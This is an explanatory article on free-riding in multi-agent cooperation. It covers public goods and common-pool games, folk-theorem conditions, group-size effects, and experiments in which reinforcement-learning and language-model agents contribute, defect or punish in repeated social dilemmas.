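# Free-riding in long-run multi-agent cooperation and the incentive designs proposed to prevent it

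## What is free-riding, and which games model it?

Free-riding means benefiting from a shared good while contributing less than the group needs and leaving others to bear the cost. A resident who evades the local tax still walks home under the street lamps, and a fishing crew that ignores a catch limit still profits from the fish that other crews leave in the sea. David Hume observed in 1739–40 that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a shared meadow, but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the expense to the rest. The economist Mancur Olson published the first book-length study in 1965, and in 1990 the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described how some communities had sustained shared natural resources without state regulation or private ownership. AI researchers now study the same problem in groups of artificial agents that share a resource or a task. The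 remedies in all these fields are incentive designs, which change the rewards, information or rules of an interaction to make contributing worthwhile for each agent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* attributes the incentive to free-ride to three conditions: each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member probably loses more by contributing than they gain from it, and one member's choice has little effect on what the others do. The third condition is weaker when members interact repeatedly, since the others can respond later to a refusal to contribute. If everyone decides not to contribute for these reasons, the group may produce nothing. This is the worst form of the free-rider problem, although strictly nobody is free-riding, since there is no benefit to take.

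An agent can also fail to contribute for reasons unrelated to this incentive. It may lack the means or skill, or it may have misunderstood the rules. The group may also have failed to coordinate, as when two people agree to meet at the cathedral and one goes to St Patrick's while the other goes to St Brendan's. Both wanted to meet, and a single message would have fixed the problem. A free-rider, by contrast, can withhold its contribution even when it fully understands the situation.

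### The public goods game

Economists study the incentive in its barest form with the public goods game. Each of N agents holds an endowment e and chooses how much of it, c, to put into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor r, and all the agents share it equally, whoever paid in. Agent i ends up with

payoff of i = e − c_i + (r/N) × (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N)

where r lies between 1 and N. Below 1, pooling would destroy value and the group would do better to leave the pool empty. Above N, every contributed token would bring its owner back more than a token, and self-interest alone would fill the pool.

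Take four agents with 20 tokens each and r = 1.6. If all of them contribute everything, the pool of 80 grows to 128 and each agent receives 32. If none contributes, each keeps its 20. If three contribute and one withholds, the pool of 60 grows to 96 and pays out 24 to everyone, so the contributors have 24 and the free-rider has 44. One agent's payoff, for every number of others who contribute in full, looks like this:

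| Others who contribute all 20 tokens | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from contributing 20 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| Payoff from withholding | 20 | 28 | 36 | 44 |

A player who withholds all 20 tokens earns 12 more in every column than one who contributes them. Each contributed token returns only r/N = 0.4 to its owner, a loss of 0.6, so contributing all 20 loses 12. The group as a whole receives 1.6 for each token contributed.

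Game theorists call a choice dominant if it gives an agent the highest payoff whatever the others do. Withholding is dominant in this game, so an agent that cares only about its own payoff does not have to predict what the others will choose. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own. The four agents are in equilibrium when they all withhold, since any one that switched to contributing would see its payoff fall from 20 to 8. Full contribution by all four is not an equilibrium, because any one of them could raise its payoff from 32 to 44 by withholding. An equilibrium is not necessarily good for the agents in it. Here, all four would prefer 32 to 20, but none of them can get there by acting alone.

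A situation like this, in which each agent gains by not cooperating but all are worse off if none cooperates, is a social dilemma. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) separates two motives for defecting, or refusing to cooperate. Greed is the gain from exploiting those who cooperate, and fear is the wish not to be exploited. The public goods game contains both greed (44 instead of 32) and fear (20 instead of 8). The Stag Hunt game contains only fear. Two hunters who cooperate get 4 each, one who defects on a cooperating partner gets 3 and leaves the partner with 0, and two defectors get 1 each. A hunter who is sure the partner will cooperate has no reason to defect, so assurance is enough to solve the problem. Assurance doesn't help in the public goods game, because an agent certain that the others will contribute still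 earns 12 more by withholding.

People in laboratory experiments usually contribute something, but some may do so by mistake. The predicted contribution is zero, so a player who misunderstands the game can only give too much, which looks like generosity. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, tried to measure how much of this apparent generosity was confusion. His subjects played ten rounds in changing groups of five. Some earned money according to their tokens, as is usual, and others according to their rank within the group. Payment by rank kept withholding as the best choice but removed any joint gain from cooperating, so a contribution there was most likely a mistake. Contributions were 44% of the endowment under the usual payment and about 13% under payment by rank. In a third condition, players saw their rank but were paid by tokens. By comparing how many players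 gave anything in each condition, Andreoni attributed 43% of cooperative choices to kindness and 33% to confusion, and could not assign the rest. The share attributed to confusion fell from 81% in the first round to 14% in the last.

Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, withheld the information players needed to understand the game and found that learning under these conditions accounted for 41% of the change in contributions over the rounds of a standard game. Contributions may therefore fall because some players are discovering free-riding, as well as because others have lost patience with free-riders. Either explanation could also apply to an artificial agent that starts out generous and later contributes less.

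### Common-pool resources

Groups can also overuse goods that nobody has to produce. A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, pasture or groundwater basin, is a renewable stock that any agent can draw on and that collapses if the group draws too much. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, describe it as a stock and a flow. Agents take from the flow, whose size depends on how much stock remains. An agent that takes a unit gets all of the benefit, while everyone shares the loss of future flow, so self-interested agents keep taking as long as their own share of that loss is smaller than their gain.

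Suppose one of four agents takes an extra fish worth 1, and the group loses 1.6 as a result in fish that will never hatch. If the four share the loss equally, the taker loses 0.4 and comes out 0.6 ahead, the same amount it would gain by withholding a token in the public goods game.

People tend to provide too little of a public good, so cooperating means doing something costly, whereas they tend to take too much of a common-pool resource, so cooperating means leaving some of it alone. One person's use of a public good, such as a street lamp, leaves just as much for others, but a fish taken from a common pool is no longer available to anyone else. Mistakes also affect the two kinds of game differently. Andreoni points out that in laboratory common-pool games, the equilibrium usually lies between taking nothing and taking everything, so confused players err in both directions and their errors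 tend to cancel out.

### Learning agents and language-model agents

Two kinds of artificial agent play these games, and "payoff" means something different for each. A learning agent acquires its behaviour through reinforcement learning. After every step the environment returns a number, the reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The payoff is the sum of these rewards, with later ones counting for slightly less. In the experiments of Leibo and colleagues, each step of delay reduced a reward's weight by 1%. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent observes. Because the payoff shapes this policy, successful training will tend to produce agents that withhold if withholding is dominant.

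A language-model agent is a large language model that reads a description of its situation and chooses an action. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which the model receives the rules, its view of the map, a record of its experience and its own notes at each step, then replies with one action and at most one change to the notes. The payoff is a score described in the prompt. The score is not used to retrain the model, which has habits from earlier training and may or may not try to maximise it. Dominance therefore shows what a score-maximiser would do, but experiments are needed to find out how closely a given model resembles one.

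### Clean Up and Commons Harvest

In the public goods game, cooperating is a single move. Keeping a river clean or preserving a pasture takes many actions over time, which an agent may carry out well or badly, fully or partly, and often without seeing what the others are doing. Leibo and colleagues therefore treated cooperation as a property of policies and introduced the sequential social dilemma, a social dilemma played over many steps in a simulated world. Two such worlds have become standard, both small grids seen from above in which agents move around and earn 1 point for every apple they collect.

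Clean Up is a public goods problem. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes the original version, in which five agents share an orchard and a river. Waste builds up in the river until it covers 40% of the water. Apples grow more slowly as the waste increases, and at 40% they stop growing. The river starts at that level, so nobody eats until somebody cleans. Cleaning earns no reward. It also works only at short range, according to the rules in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a widely used collection of such games, so a cleaner has to leave the orchard and cannot harvest in the meantime. The agents who stay in the orchard eat the apples that grow as a result of the cleaning.

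In Commons Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. In the version of Hughes and colleagues, an empty spot regrows an apple with a probability of 5% per step if at least three apples are within two squares of it, 2% with two apples, 0.5% with one, and zero with none. An agent that thins a patch from three apples to one therefore cuts each empty spot's chance of regrowth to a tenth, and an agent that picks the last apple stops the patch from regrowing until the game resets. Agents contribute by leaving apples unpicked, but any other agent can eat the apples they leave. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a faster suite of these worlds, includes variants with walls. In one variant, a single agent can defend the entrance to a room of apples, while another requires two agents to do so.

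In both games, a group can also fail because its agents lack skill, not only because they free-ride. Perolat and colleagues trained an agent alone on a small map of a similar commons game they had built, and it learned to harvest sustainably. An agent alone in an orchard suffers all the consequences of over-picking, so the result suggests that groups which strip the same kind of orchard bare are responding to the presence of others and do not simply lack the ability to learn.

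For language-model agents, *OpenSocialJax* builds a similar check into Clean Up. Agents there must combine two tools in the right order before they can clean anything. Only seven of the sixteen possible combinations work, and those seven change from one episode to the next. The researchers record what each agent has discovered, so they can tell whether an agent that never cleans has found a working combination. Agents made nearly all their discoveries in the first two of five trials, yet the cleaning became concentrated among fewer of them. Ignorance does not easily explain this, though a sensible division of labour might explain part of it.

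The score alone can hide free-riding, since a free-rider among diligent cleaners scores very well. *SocialJax* therefore also measures behaviour directly, by counting the water tiles cleaned in Clean Up and the apples remaining in Commons Harvest.

### Schelling diagrams

No formula gives the payoffs in such a world, so anyone who calls it a social dilemma has to show that it is one. The usual way is to draw a Schelling diagram, which the economist Thomas Schelling introduced in 1973. The horizontal axis gives the number of other agents who cooperate. One line shows what an agent earns by cooperating, and another shows what it earns by defecting.

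The table for the public goods game gives the values for a Schelling diagram. As more of the other agents cooperate, the payoff for defecting rises from 20 to 44 and the payoff for cooperating rises from 8 to 32. Defecting always yields more, so it is dominant, and in equilibrium nobody cooperates. Both payoffs rise, so every agent gains when another cooperates. The equilibrium is bad because each agent gets 20, when each would get 32 if all cooperated. Hughes and colleagues use a slightly weaker formal definition of a sequential social dilemma. Universal cooperation must yield more than universal defection and more than being exploited, and defecting must yield more than cooperating either when few others cooperate (fear) or when many do (greed). Stag Hunt also meets these conditions, so a sequential social dilemma need not have the full structure of the public goods game.

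To draw these diagrams for a simulated world, researchers need agents that reliably cooperate or defect. Hughes and colleagues got them by removing some agents' ability to clean in Clean Up and barring some agents from picking in sparse areas of the orchard, then training them under those limits. Both games turned out to be social dilemmas. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also conclude from the same diagrams that even exploited cooperators earn more than agents do when everyone defects. In the four-agent example, this is true only when at least three agents contribute. Each contributor then receives at least 24, whereas a lone contributor receives 8.

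In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained defectors on their own reward alone and cooperators on a reward that the agents partly shared. They then ran 225 episodes for every possible mix of the two. In Commons Harvest with seven agents, an agent always got more reward by defecting, but every additional cooperator raised the group's total. In Clean Up, the total jumped between one cooperator and two, because at least two agents must clean at once to bring the pollution down. This adds a coordination problem to the dilemma. Both types tended to clean, but the cooperators started at a lower level of pollution. A Schelling diagram compares only the two policies chosen for it, so the one for Clean Up compares cleaning early with cleaning late.

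Willis and colleagues also tested an environment that only looked like a dilemma. Five agents forage for mushrooms. A red one gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 2 points split among all five, so the eater's own share is 0.4, the same as the return on a token in the public goods game. Agents trained in the ordinary way ate almost only red mushrooms. But the diagram showed that an agent generally earned more over a whole episode by eating green, because eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and the others would later eat the extra green ones and share the points. The agents lost points through what looked like free-riding because they had not learned to connect eating a green mushroom with rewards that arrived many steps later.

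## Why does repeated interaction not end free-riding by itself?

Withholding is the dominant strategy when a public goods game lasts a single round. If the same agents keep meeting, each can base its next contribution on what the others did before, so a free-rider risks losing the others' contributions in every later round. Game theorists knew by the 1950s that this threat can sustain cooperation, but nobody had published the result, which is why it is called the folk theorem.

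### The folk theorem and grim trigger

A repeated game is the same game played over a series of rounds. The continuation probability, δ, is the chance that another round follows the current one. Agents who are certain to keep playing but care less about later payoffs face the same calculation, with δ as the weight they give the next round relative to the current one.

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) shows that if δ is high enough, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium as long as it gives each agent more than the lowest payoff the others can force on that agent. In the public goods game this lowest payoff is 20, since an agent can always keep its own tokens. Full contribution gives everyone 32, so it can be an equilibrium when δ is high enough.

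The simplest strategy that sustains full contribution is grim trigger. An agent that follows it contributes everything in the first round and goes on doing so as long as everyone else does. Once anyone withholds, it withholds for the rest of the game. Suppose all four agents follow grim trigger and one of them considers withholding. It would gain 12 at once, by getting 44 instead of 32. In every later round it would get 20 instead of 32, a loss of 12. The expected number of later rounds is δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). Withholding therefore doesn't pay if

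12 ≤ 12 × δ/(1 − δ)

which is true when δ is at least 0.5. For any group size N, endowment e and multiplier r, the immediate gain is (1 − r/N)e and the loss in each later round is (r − 1)e. The general condition is

δ ≥ (1 − r/N)/(r − r/N)

A threat deters only if the agents would carry it out. In the public goods game they would, because an agent that expects the others to withhold does best by withholding too. Grim trigger is therefore a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its own strategy after any history of play. In other games the harshest punishment also hurts those who impose it, so Fudenberg and Maskin had to design strategies that reward agents for having punished. The public goods game doesn't need these rewards. A more complex strategy also couldn't sustain full contribution when δ is below 0.5, because no punishment can push an agent's payoff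 below 20.

The condition is fairly easy to meet, because at δ = 0.5 the agents expect to play only two rounds. With r fixed at 1.6, the threshold for δ rises to 0.62 for 100 agents and cannot exceed 1/r = 0.625 for a group of any size. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of this theory, concludes that there is no obvious reason why larger groups should find cooperation harder when everyone sees every action.

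The effective length of a round depends on how quickly the other agents can respond. At the 1% discount per step that Leibo and colleagues used, a reward 69 steps away is worth half as much as an immediate one. If the payoffs of the standard example accrued step by step, and the other agents took more than 69 steps to notice a free-rider and stop contributing, the threat of losing their contributions would be too weak to deter free-riding.

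Four further problems limit what the theorem guarantees. The agents may know when the game will end, universal free-riding remains an equilibrium, withholding contributions to punish a free-rider also harms contributors, and agents make mistakes.

### A known last round

Suppose the four agents know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In round ten, contributing can't earn them anything later, so all of them withhold. In round nine, they know that everyone will withhold in round ten whatever happens, so they have no reason to contribute then either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, and it would hold for ten thousand rounds as well as ten. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) shows that when the number of rounds is fixed, defection in every round is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma among any number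 of players, though it also shows that a group able to expel defectors can escape this result.

Backward induction requires each agent to be sure that the others will reason in the same way. If there is a small chance that another player follows grim trigger regardless of its interests, a self-interested player may contribute in the early rounds to avoid triggering punishment, or to make others think that it is such a player itself. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that a small doubt of this kind can restore cooperation in a long game with a known end. They also proved that different kinds of doubt can support any outcome the folk theorem allows, so the argument explains why agents might cooperate but doesn't predict how much.

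People don't behave as backward induction predicts. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, had students play a game they knew would last ten rounds. In groups of 100, nearly 40% contributed nothing in the last round, but 15–20% contributed everything. The zeros also overstate deliberate free-riding, because the software entered a zero whenever a student missed the deadline, which happened for roughly 35–45% of decisions in the later rounds of these large groups. A known end doesn't always reduce cooperation. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, cite an earlier experiment by Bigoni and colleagues in which pairs who could change their choice at any moment cooperated more when the end was fixed than when it was random.

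### Choosing between equilibria

When the end is uncertain, full contribution can be an equilibrium, but it is never the only one. If every agent plans to withhold forever, none can gain by contributing, however high δ is.

The folk theorem also allows arrangements that include a permanent free-rider. Suppose three agents contribute everything in every round and the fourth never contributes. The contributors get 24 each, which is still more than the 20 they would get if the arrangement collapsed. A contributor that stopped would gain 12 at once and lose 4 in each later round, so the arrangement is an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.75. Although repetition can deter free-riding, here the prospect of losing future payoffs gives contributors a reason to tolerate it.

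An agent therefore has to guess which equilibrium the others are playing. Suppose δ is 0.9, so that an agent expects nine more rounds, and each of the others follows either grim trigger or a plan to withhold forever. Contributing in the first round lowers the agent's payoff by 12 and brings later gains of 9 × 12 = 108 only if all three of the others follow grim trigger. If the agent thinks each one does so independently with probability p, contributing is worthwhile when p³ × 108 is at least 12, which requires p to be at least 48%. With 100 agents and the same r, p must be at least 98%, because the later gains disappear if even one of the other 99 withholds. The confidence an agent needs in each of the others thus rises steeply with group size, even though the grim-trigger threshold hardly changes.

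Martínez-Martínez and Normann tested whether this uncertainty matters in practice. They divided people into groups of two, three, four, six and nine for a series of 21 games, each lasting a minute on average and ending at random. They kept the payoffs for full cooperation, full defection, a lone cooperator and a lone defector the same across group sizes, so the grim-trigger threshold did not vary with group size. It was 0.5 or 0.67, depending on the payoffs. The continuation probability was 0.998 for each tenth of a second, so cooperation could always be an equilibrium. Their basic four-player game is the standard example on a different scale.

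Pairs cooperated 57% of the time, compared with 13% for groups of nine. Groups of four or more hardly ever reached full cooperation. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more over the 21 games, but larger groups did not.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to the risk of cooperating alone. They calculated how high δ must be for grim trigger to pay if each of the others is as likely to defect forever as to follow it. The answer is

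δ* = (g + l)/(g + l + (1/2)^(N − 2))

where g is what a lone defector gains and l is what a lone cooperator loses, both as multiples of the gain from full cooperation. In the standard example both equal 1. This stricter threshold is 0.67 for a pair, 0.89 for four players and 0.996 for nine. It moves in the same direction as the results, but it doesn't fully explain them, because even 0.996 is below the 0.998 that the players faced. The formula also includes the loss from cooperating alone, which has no effect on the grim-trigger threshold.

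### Withholding as punishment

In a pair, an agent that stops contributing in retaliation hurts only the partner who let it down, but in a larger group it hurts all the other members. Suppose one of the four agents free-rides and one of the contributors responds by withholding too. The free-rider's payoff falls from 44 to 36, while the retaliating agent's rises from 24 to 36. The two remaining contributors drop from 24 to 16, which is less than they would get if nobody contributed, so they now have a good reason to stop as well. They also cannot tell from the second agent's contribution whether it is punishing the first or has simply joined it.

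The free-rider still finishes every round 20 tokens ahead of any agent that contributes in full. Large groups need free-riders to finish behind. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) observes that such groups usually cooperate by monitoring individuals and punishing those who break the rules. For example, Quebec's maple syrup federation, a legal cartel of more than 7,000 producers, can search a rule-breaker's premises and seize the syrup. In related work, Sugaya and Wolitzky found that cooperation survives a few members who always defect only if the group can hold their payoffs below the average. A large population almost certainly contains such defectors, and if punishing them lowers everyone else's payoff just as much, the other members do better to defect as well.

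Henrich and Boyd (2001) report a 1988 result by Boyd and Richerson that natural selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in the repeated dilemma in groups of more than about ten, unless the members are close relatives. In *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*, Takezawa called this conclusion premature because the evolutionary model behind it assumed that agents either cooperate fully or stop altogether. Letting agents gradually adjust their contributions to the average of the others significantly changed the result in Takezawa's model.

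A graded response does less damage to contributors than grim trigger, but people may not use it that way. In a second version of their experiment, Martínez-Martínez and Normann let players choose any level of cooperation between none and full, and cooperation fell sharply. They suggest that players used the intermediate levels to escalate conflicts rather than to build trust gradually.

### Errors and noisy observation

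Under grim trigger, a single mistake ends cooperation permanently. Suppose each agent accidentally fails to contribute in 1% of rounds, perhaps because a message got lost. With four agents, at least one error occurs in about 4% of rounds (1 − 0.99⁴), so cooperation lasts about 25 rounds on average. With 100 agents, at least one error occurs in about 63% of rounds, so cooperation usually ends in the first or second round.

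A forgiving strategy limits the punishment and then resumes cooperation. In the standard example, four patient agents can deter free-riding by withholding their contributions for two rounds after every missing one. This lets them recover from mistakes with only a small loss in average payoff, from almost 32 tokens to 31.

This rule fails for 100 agents with the same r. Errors alone trigger a punishment in 63% of rounds, so an agent that withholds raises the chance of punishment by only 37 percentage points. Even if each punishment lasted forever, the agent's expected loss would be about 7 tokens, against an immediate gain of 19. The group can improve on this by overlooking a few missing contributions:

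| Missing contributions overlooked | Rounds of withholding needed | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | no length is enough | – |
| 2 | 33 | 23 |
| 4 | 189 | 27 |

A more tolerant group punishes fewer accidents and earns more. But one agent's choice is then less likely to trigger punishment, so each punishment has to last longer, and the agents must care about payoffs hundreds of rounds away. All these figures are for agents with almost perfect patience.

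Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed the same trade-off in a cartel. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price may mean either that a rival has secretly produced more or that demand is weak. The firms restrict output while the price stays above a chosen level. If it falls below, they compete for several periods, then restrict output again. These price wars deter cheating, but they also break out when weak demand pushes the price below the chosen level. The firms must then carry them out even though they know nobody has cheated, because otherwise cheating would be profitable.

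A group can avoid some of this waste if it has evidence about who failed to contribute. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) shows that the folk theorem still holds under noisy observation if deviations by different players have statistically distinguishable effects on what the group observes. The group can then shift future payoffs from the likely deviator to someone else instead of lowering everyone's. Agents who see only the total in the pool cannot do this, since 20 missing tokens look the same whoever kept them. Bengt Holmström's theorem on hidden effort in teams concerns the same problem.

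Wolitzky points out that this result leaves open how patient the players must be as the group grows. In principle, very weak evidence can suffice if the future reward or punishment is enormous, but only extremely patient players would respond to it. Sugaya and Wolitzky worked out how group size, patience and information are related, and they illustrate the problem with a signal that shows only whether everyone cooperated. If nobody makes mistakes, this one bit of information per round can sustain cooperation in a group of any size, because a single defection always changes it. If each player errs with some fixed probability, the signal in a large group nearly always shows a defection, so one player's choice hardly affects it.

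Their general result compares the discount rate, 1 − δ, with the amount of information per player that the group's signal can carry each round. If the discount rate is much larger, players behave almost as if there were no future. For a given δ, the information the group needs therefore grows in proportion to its size. The information in a single shared measure, such as a team's output or the pollution in a common water source, doesn't grow in this way. The river in Clean Up gives agents only this kind of signal, unless they can also see who is cleaning it. Separate records of each player's actions do provide more information as the group grows, and checking a random sample of players each round can be enough.

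Groups that can only punish everyone together face a much stricter limit, because the patience they need grows almost exponentially with the number of players. Sugaya and Wolitzky think this rules out such punishments in large groups for practical purposes.

### Olson's argument about group size

Olson argued that self-interested members of a large group will not act in their common interest unless someone coerces them or offers them a separate reward for contributing. He gave three reasons why cooperation is harder in larger groups: each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, any one member is less likely to gain enough to justify providing the good alone, and organising the group takes more resources.

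The second reason has no force in the public goods game, where no agent ever gains by contributing alone. Whether the first applies depends on the good. If the multiplier r stays the same, each agent's return on its own token, r/N, shrinks as the group grows. If the good is like a street lamp, the return per token can stay the same, and r rises with N. The two cases lead to opposite predictions for the lowest δ at which grim trigger works:

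| Number of agents | 4 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r fixed at 1.6 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| r/N fixed at 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

In the first case larger groups do find it harder to cooperate, as Olson argued, but the effect is small. In the second case they find it easier, because the free-rider's gain stays at 12 while it loses far more if cooperation collapses. Pecorino (1999), in *The effect of group size on public good provision*, reached a similar conclusion for a repeated game in which the group provides a fixed amount of the good. As the group grows, the required discount factor falls towards zero, because each member's share of the cost becomes tiny while the good remains worth keeping.

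Isaac and colleagues tested the claim about group size in 87 experiments with 1,908 students. When each contributed token returned 0.30 to its owner, groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10. At a return of 0.75, group size made no clear difference. In groups of 40, lowering the return reduced contributions only when the researchers cut it to 0.03.

These results are compatible with the steep decline that Martínez-Martínez and Normann found, because the two experiments held different things constant. Isaac and colleagues fixed the return per token, so the reward for full cooperation grew with the group. At a return of 0.30, the computer showed a gain from full cooperation of 10 cents per person per round in groups of 4 and $14.50 in groups of 100. Martínez-Martínez and Normann kept the rewards the same and changed only the number of people who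 had to cooperate. Large groups can do well when cooperation is worth much more to each member, but otherwise they suffer from the difficulty of trusting many others at once. That difficulty is closer to Olson's third reason, the cost of organising, than to the shrinking share of the benefit.

### Changing partners

Retaliation deters free-riding only if the free-rider is still there to suffer from it, and turnover makes that less likely. If the game continues with probability 0.9 but each agent has a 50% chance of leaving before the next round, an agent has a 0.45 probability of facing retaliation for its choice, which is below the 0.5 needed for cooperation in the standard example. Retaliation is an even weaker deterrent if the agent can join another cooperating group after leaving.

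Frequent changes of partner weaken retaliation even if nobody leaves the population. Suppose 100 agents meet in random pairs, and a defector's immediate gain equals what it loses each time its partner later refuses to cooperate. The defector meets that partner only once in 99 rounds on average, so the partner's retaliation deters defection only if δ is at least 0.99, compared with 0.5 in a fixed pair. If agents cannot recognise one another, the partner cannot retaliate even when they do meet again.

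In theory, an anonymous population can still sustain cooperation by contagion. An agent that meets a defector starts defecting against everyone, its later partners do the same, and the defection spreads until it reaches the agent that started it. Wolitzky describes proofs by Kandori and Ellison that sufficiently patient agents can cooperate under this threat, and in Ellison's version cooperation survives rare errors. But cooperation breaks down if each agent has a small, independent chance of being one that always defects. A large population will contain several such agents, and one more defector barely changes how the others behave. A self-interested agent therefore loses almost nothing by defecting, and average payoffs fall close to those of universal defection no matter how patient the agents are.

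Names alone don't solve the problem if partners meet too rarely, because an agent learns about only one other agent in each round. Sugaya and Wolitzky showed that cooperation can return if partners also tell each other what they know about the rest of the population, which is the basis of reputation. But an agent that can change its name can escape a bad record. Friedman and Resnick showed that free names and occasional mistakes together limit how well the population can do, however patient its agents are. One way to come close to that limit is to require newcomers to cooperate from the start while established members sometimes defect against them, so that an agent loses something each time it starts again under a new name.

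## Do language-model agents free-ride in repeated games?

Some language-model agents free-ride in most rounds, while others playing under the same rules keep contributing even when it benefits nobody. Their behaviour varies with the model, the goal in the prompt, how many past rounds they can see and what they know about the other agents.

### A choice between two groups

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. At the start of each round, every agent chose between two groups with separate pools. Only one group let members spend tokens to reward or punish each other after seeing the contributions. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away. The endowment and multiplier match the standard example, but with all seven agents in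 one group, each contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to its contributor. Agents saw the last five rounds, but the researchers reshuffled the labels every round, so no agent could track a particular free-rider across rounds.

The study compared four conventional models with three early reasoning models from OpenAI, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Users can set how much reasoning effort one of these, o3-mini, applies. The researchers counted an agent as free-riding if it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

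| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Free-rode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
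| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

The models followed four patterns over time. All the conventional models raised their contributions to a high level and kept them there. The o1-mini agents gradually cut their contributions to zero and left the sanctioning group along the way. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini settled on about 10 tokens and barely changed, whatever the other agents did. At high effort, it swung between cooperating and defecting, as did o1-preview. The researchers could afford only one run of each, so these swings may be due to chance.

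o1-mini avoided the sanctioning group most often and also free-rode most. But GPT-4o-mini stayed out of that group in 41% of its choices and never free-rode, so the link is weak. The researchers also required the agents to explain their decisions and used GPT-4o to classify the explanations. GPT-4o identified free-riding as one of the reasons for 28% of o1-mini's contribution decisions, compared with 0.1% for the four conventional models.

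Sanctions could also leave a group worse off. Agents running o3-mini at high effort earned 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Only punishment destroys tokens in this game, so these agents must have lost more tokens through punishment than their contributions produced.

Neither the most cooperative model nor the least cooperative one contributed more when the multiplier rose, though a score-maximiser with any concern for the group might have. Llama-3.3-70B, the most cooperative, contributed about 94% of its endowment whether the multiplier was 1.2, 1.6 or 2.5. In a single run at 2.5, o1-mini, the least cooperative, contributed 1.4 tokens, less than its usual 5.4, even though each token returned more to it and to everyone else.

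### Contributing when it helps nobody

An agent that contributes the same amount regardless of the incentives may be contributing out of habit. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this with a collective-risk dilemma, in which a group must reach a target to avert a possible disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, they all lose it with probability p. An equal split of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round. When p is below 0.5, the group does best on average by contributing nothing, and above 0.5 it does best by reaching the target exactly.

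The researchers chose five models that companies might plausibly run in large numbers, so the results may not carry over to the strongest models. Six copies of the same model played together. When p is 0, a contribution costs its owner and helps nobody, yet four of the five models contributed about as much as they did at other levels of risk. Removing moral language from the prompt made little difference. The researchers then added an instruction that only the agent's own final payoff mattered, and most of the wasteful contributions disappeared:

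| Model | Units contributed at no risk, original prompt | At no risk, told that only its own payoff matters | At 90% risk, told the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Misunderstanding the payoffs doesn't fully explain the habit. When asked separately about low, even and high risk, the Claude, Gemini and GPT models mostly identified which of two strategies would have the higher payoff, and changed their answer as the risk changed. Under the original prompt, they still contributed almost the same at low and high risk.

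Most of the models also gave less when their partners gave more. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 10.5 units, about half its fair share, when grouped with five Grok agents, which give far more than theirs. The Grok agents usually covered the target by themselves, so the group didn't need Luna's contribution, although giving this little looks like free-riding.

### Known and uncertain endings

Qwen3-235B agents contributed 2 units in round after round, but almost all of them gave nothing in the last one. As a result, their groups reached the target in only 2% of games, although each failed group would have succeeded if its members had repeated their previous move. A single Qwen agent could also cause an otherwise reliable group to fail. Groups made up only of Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

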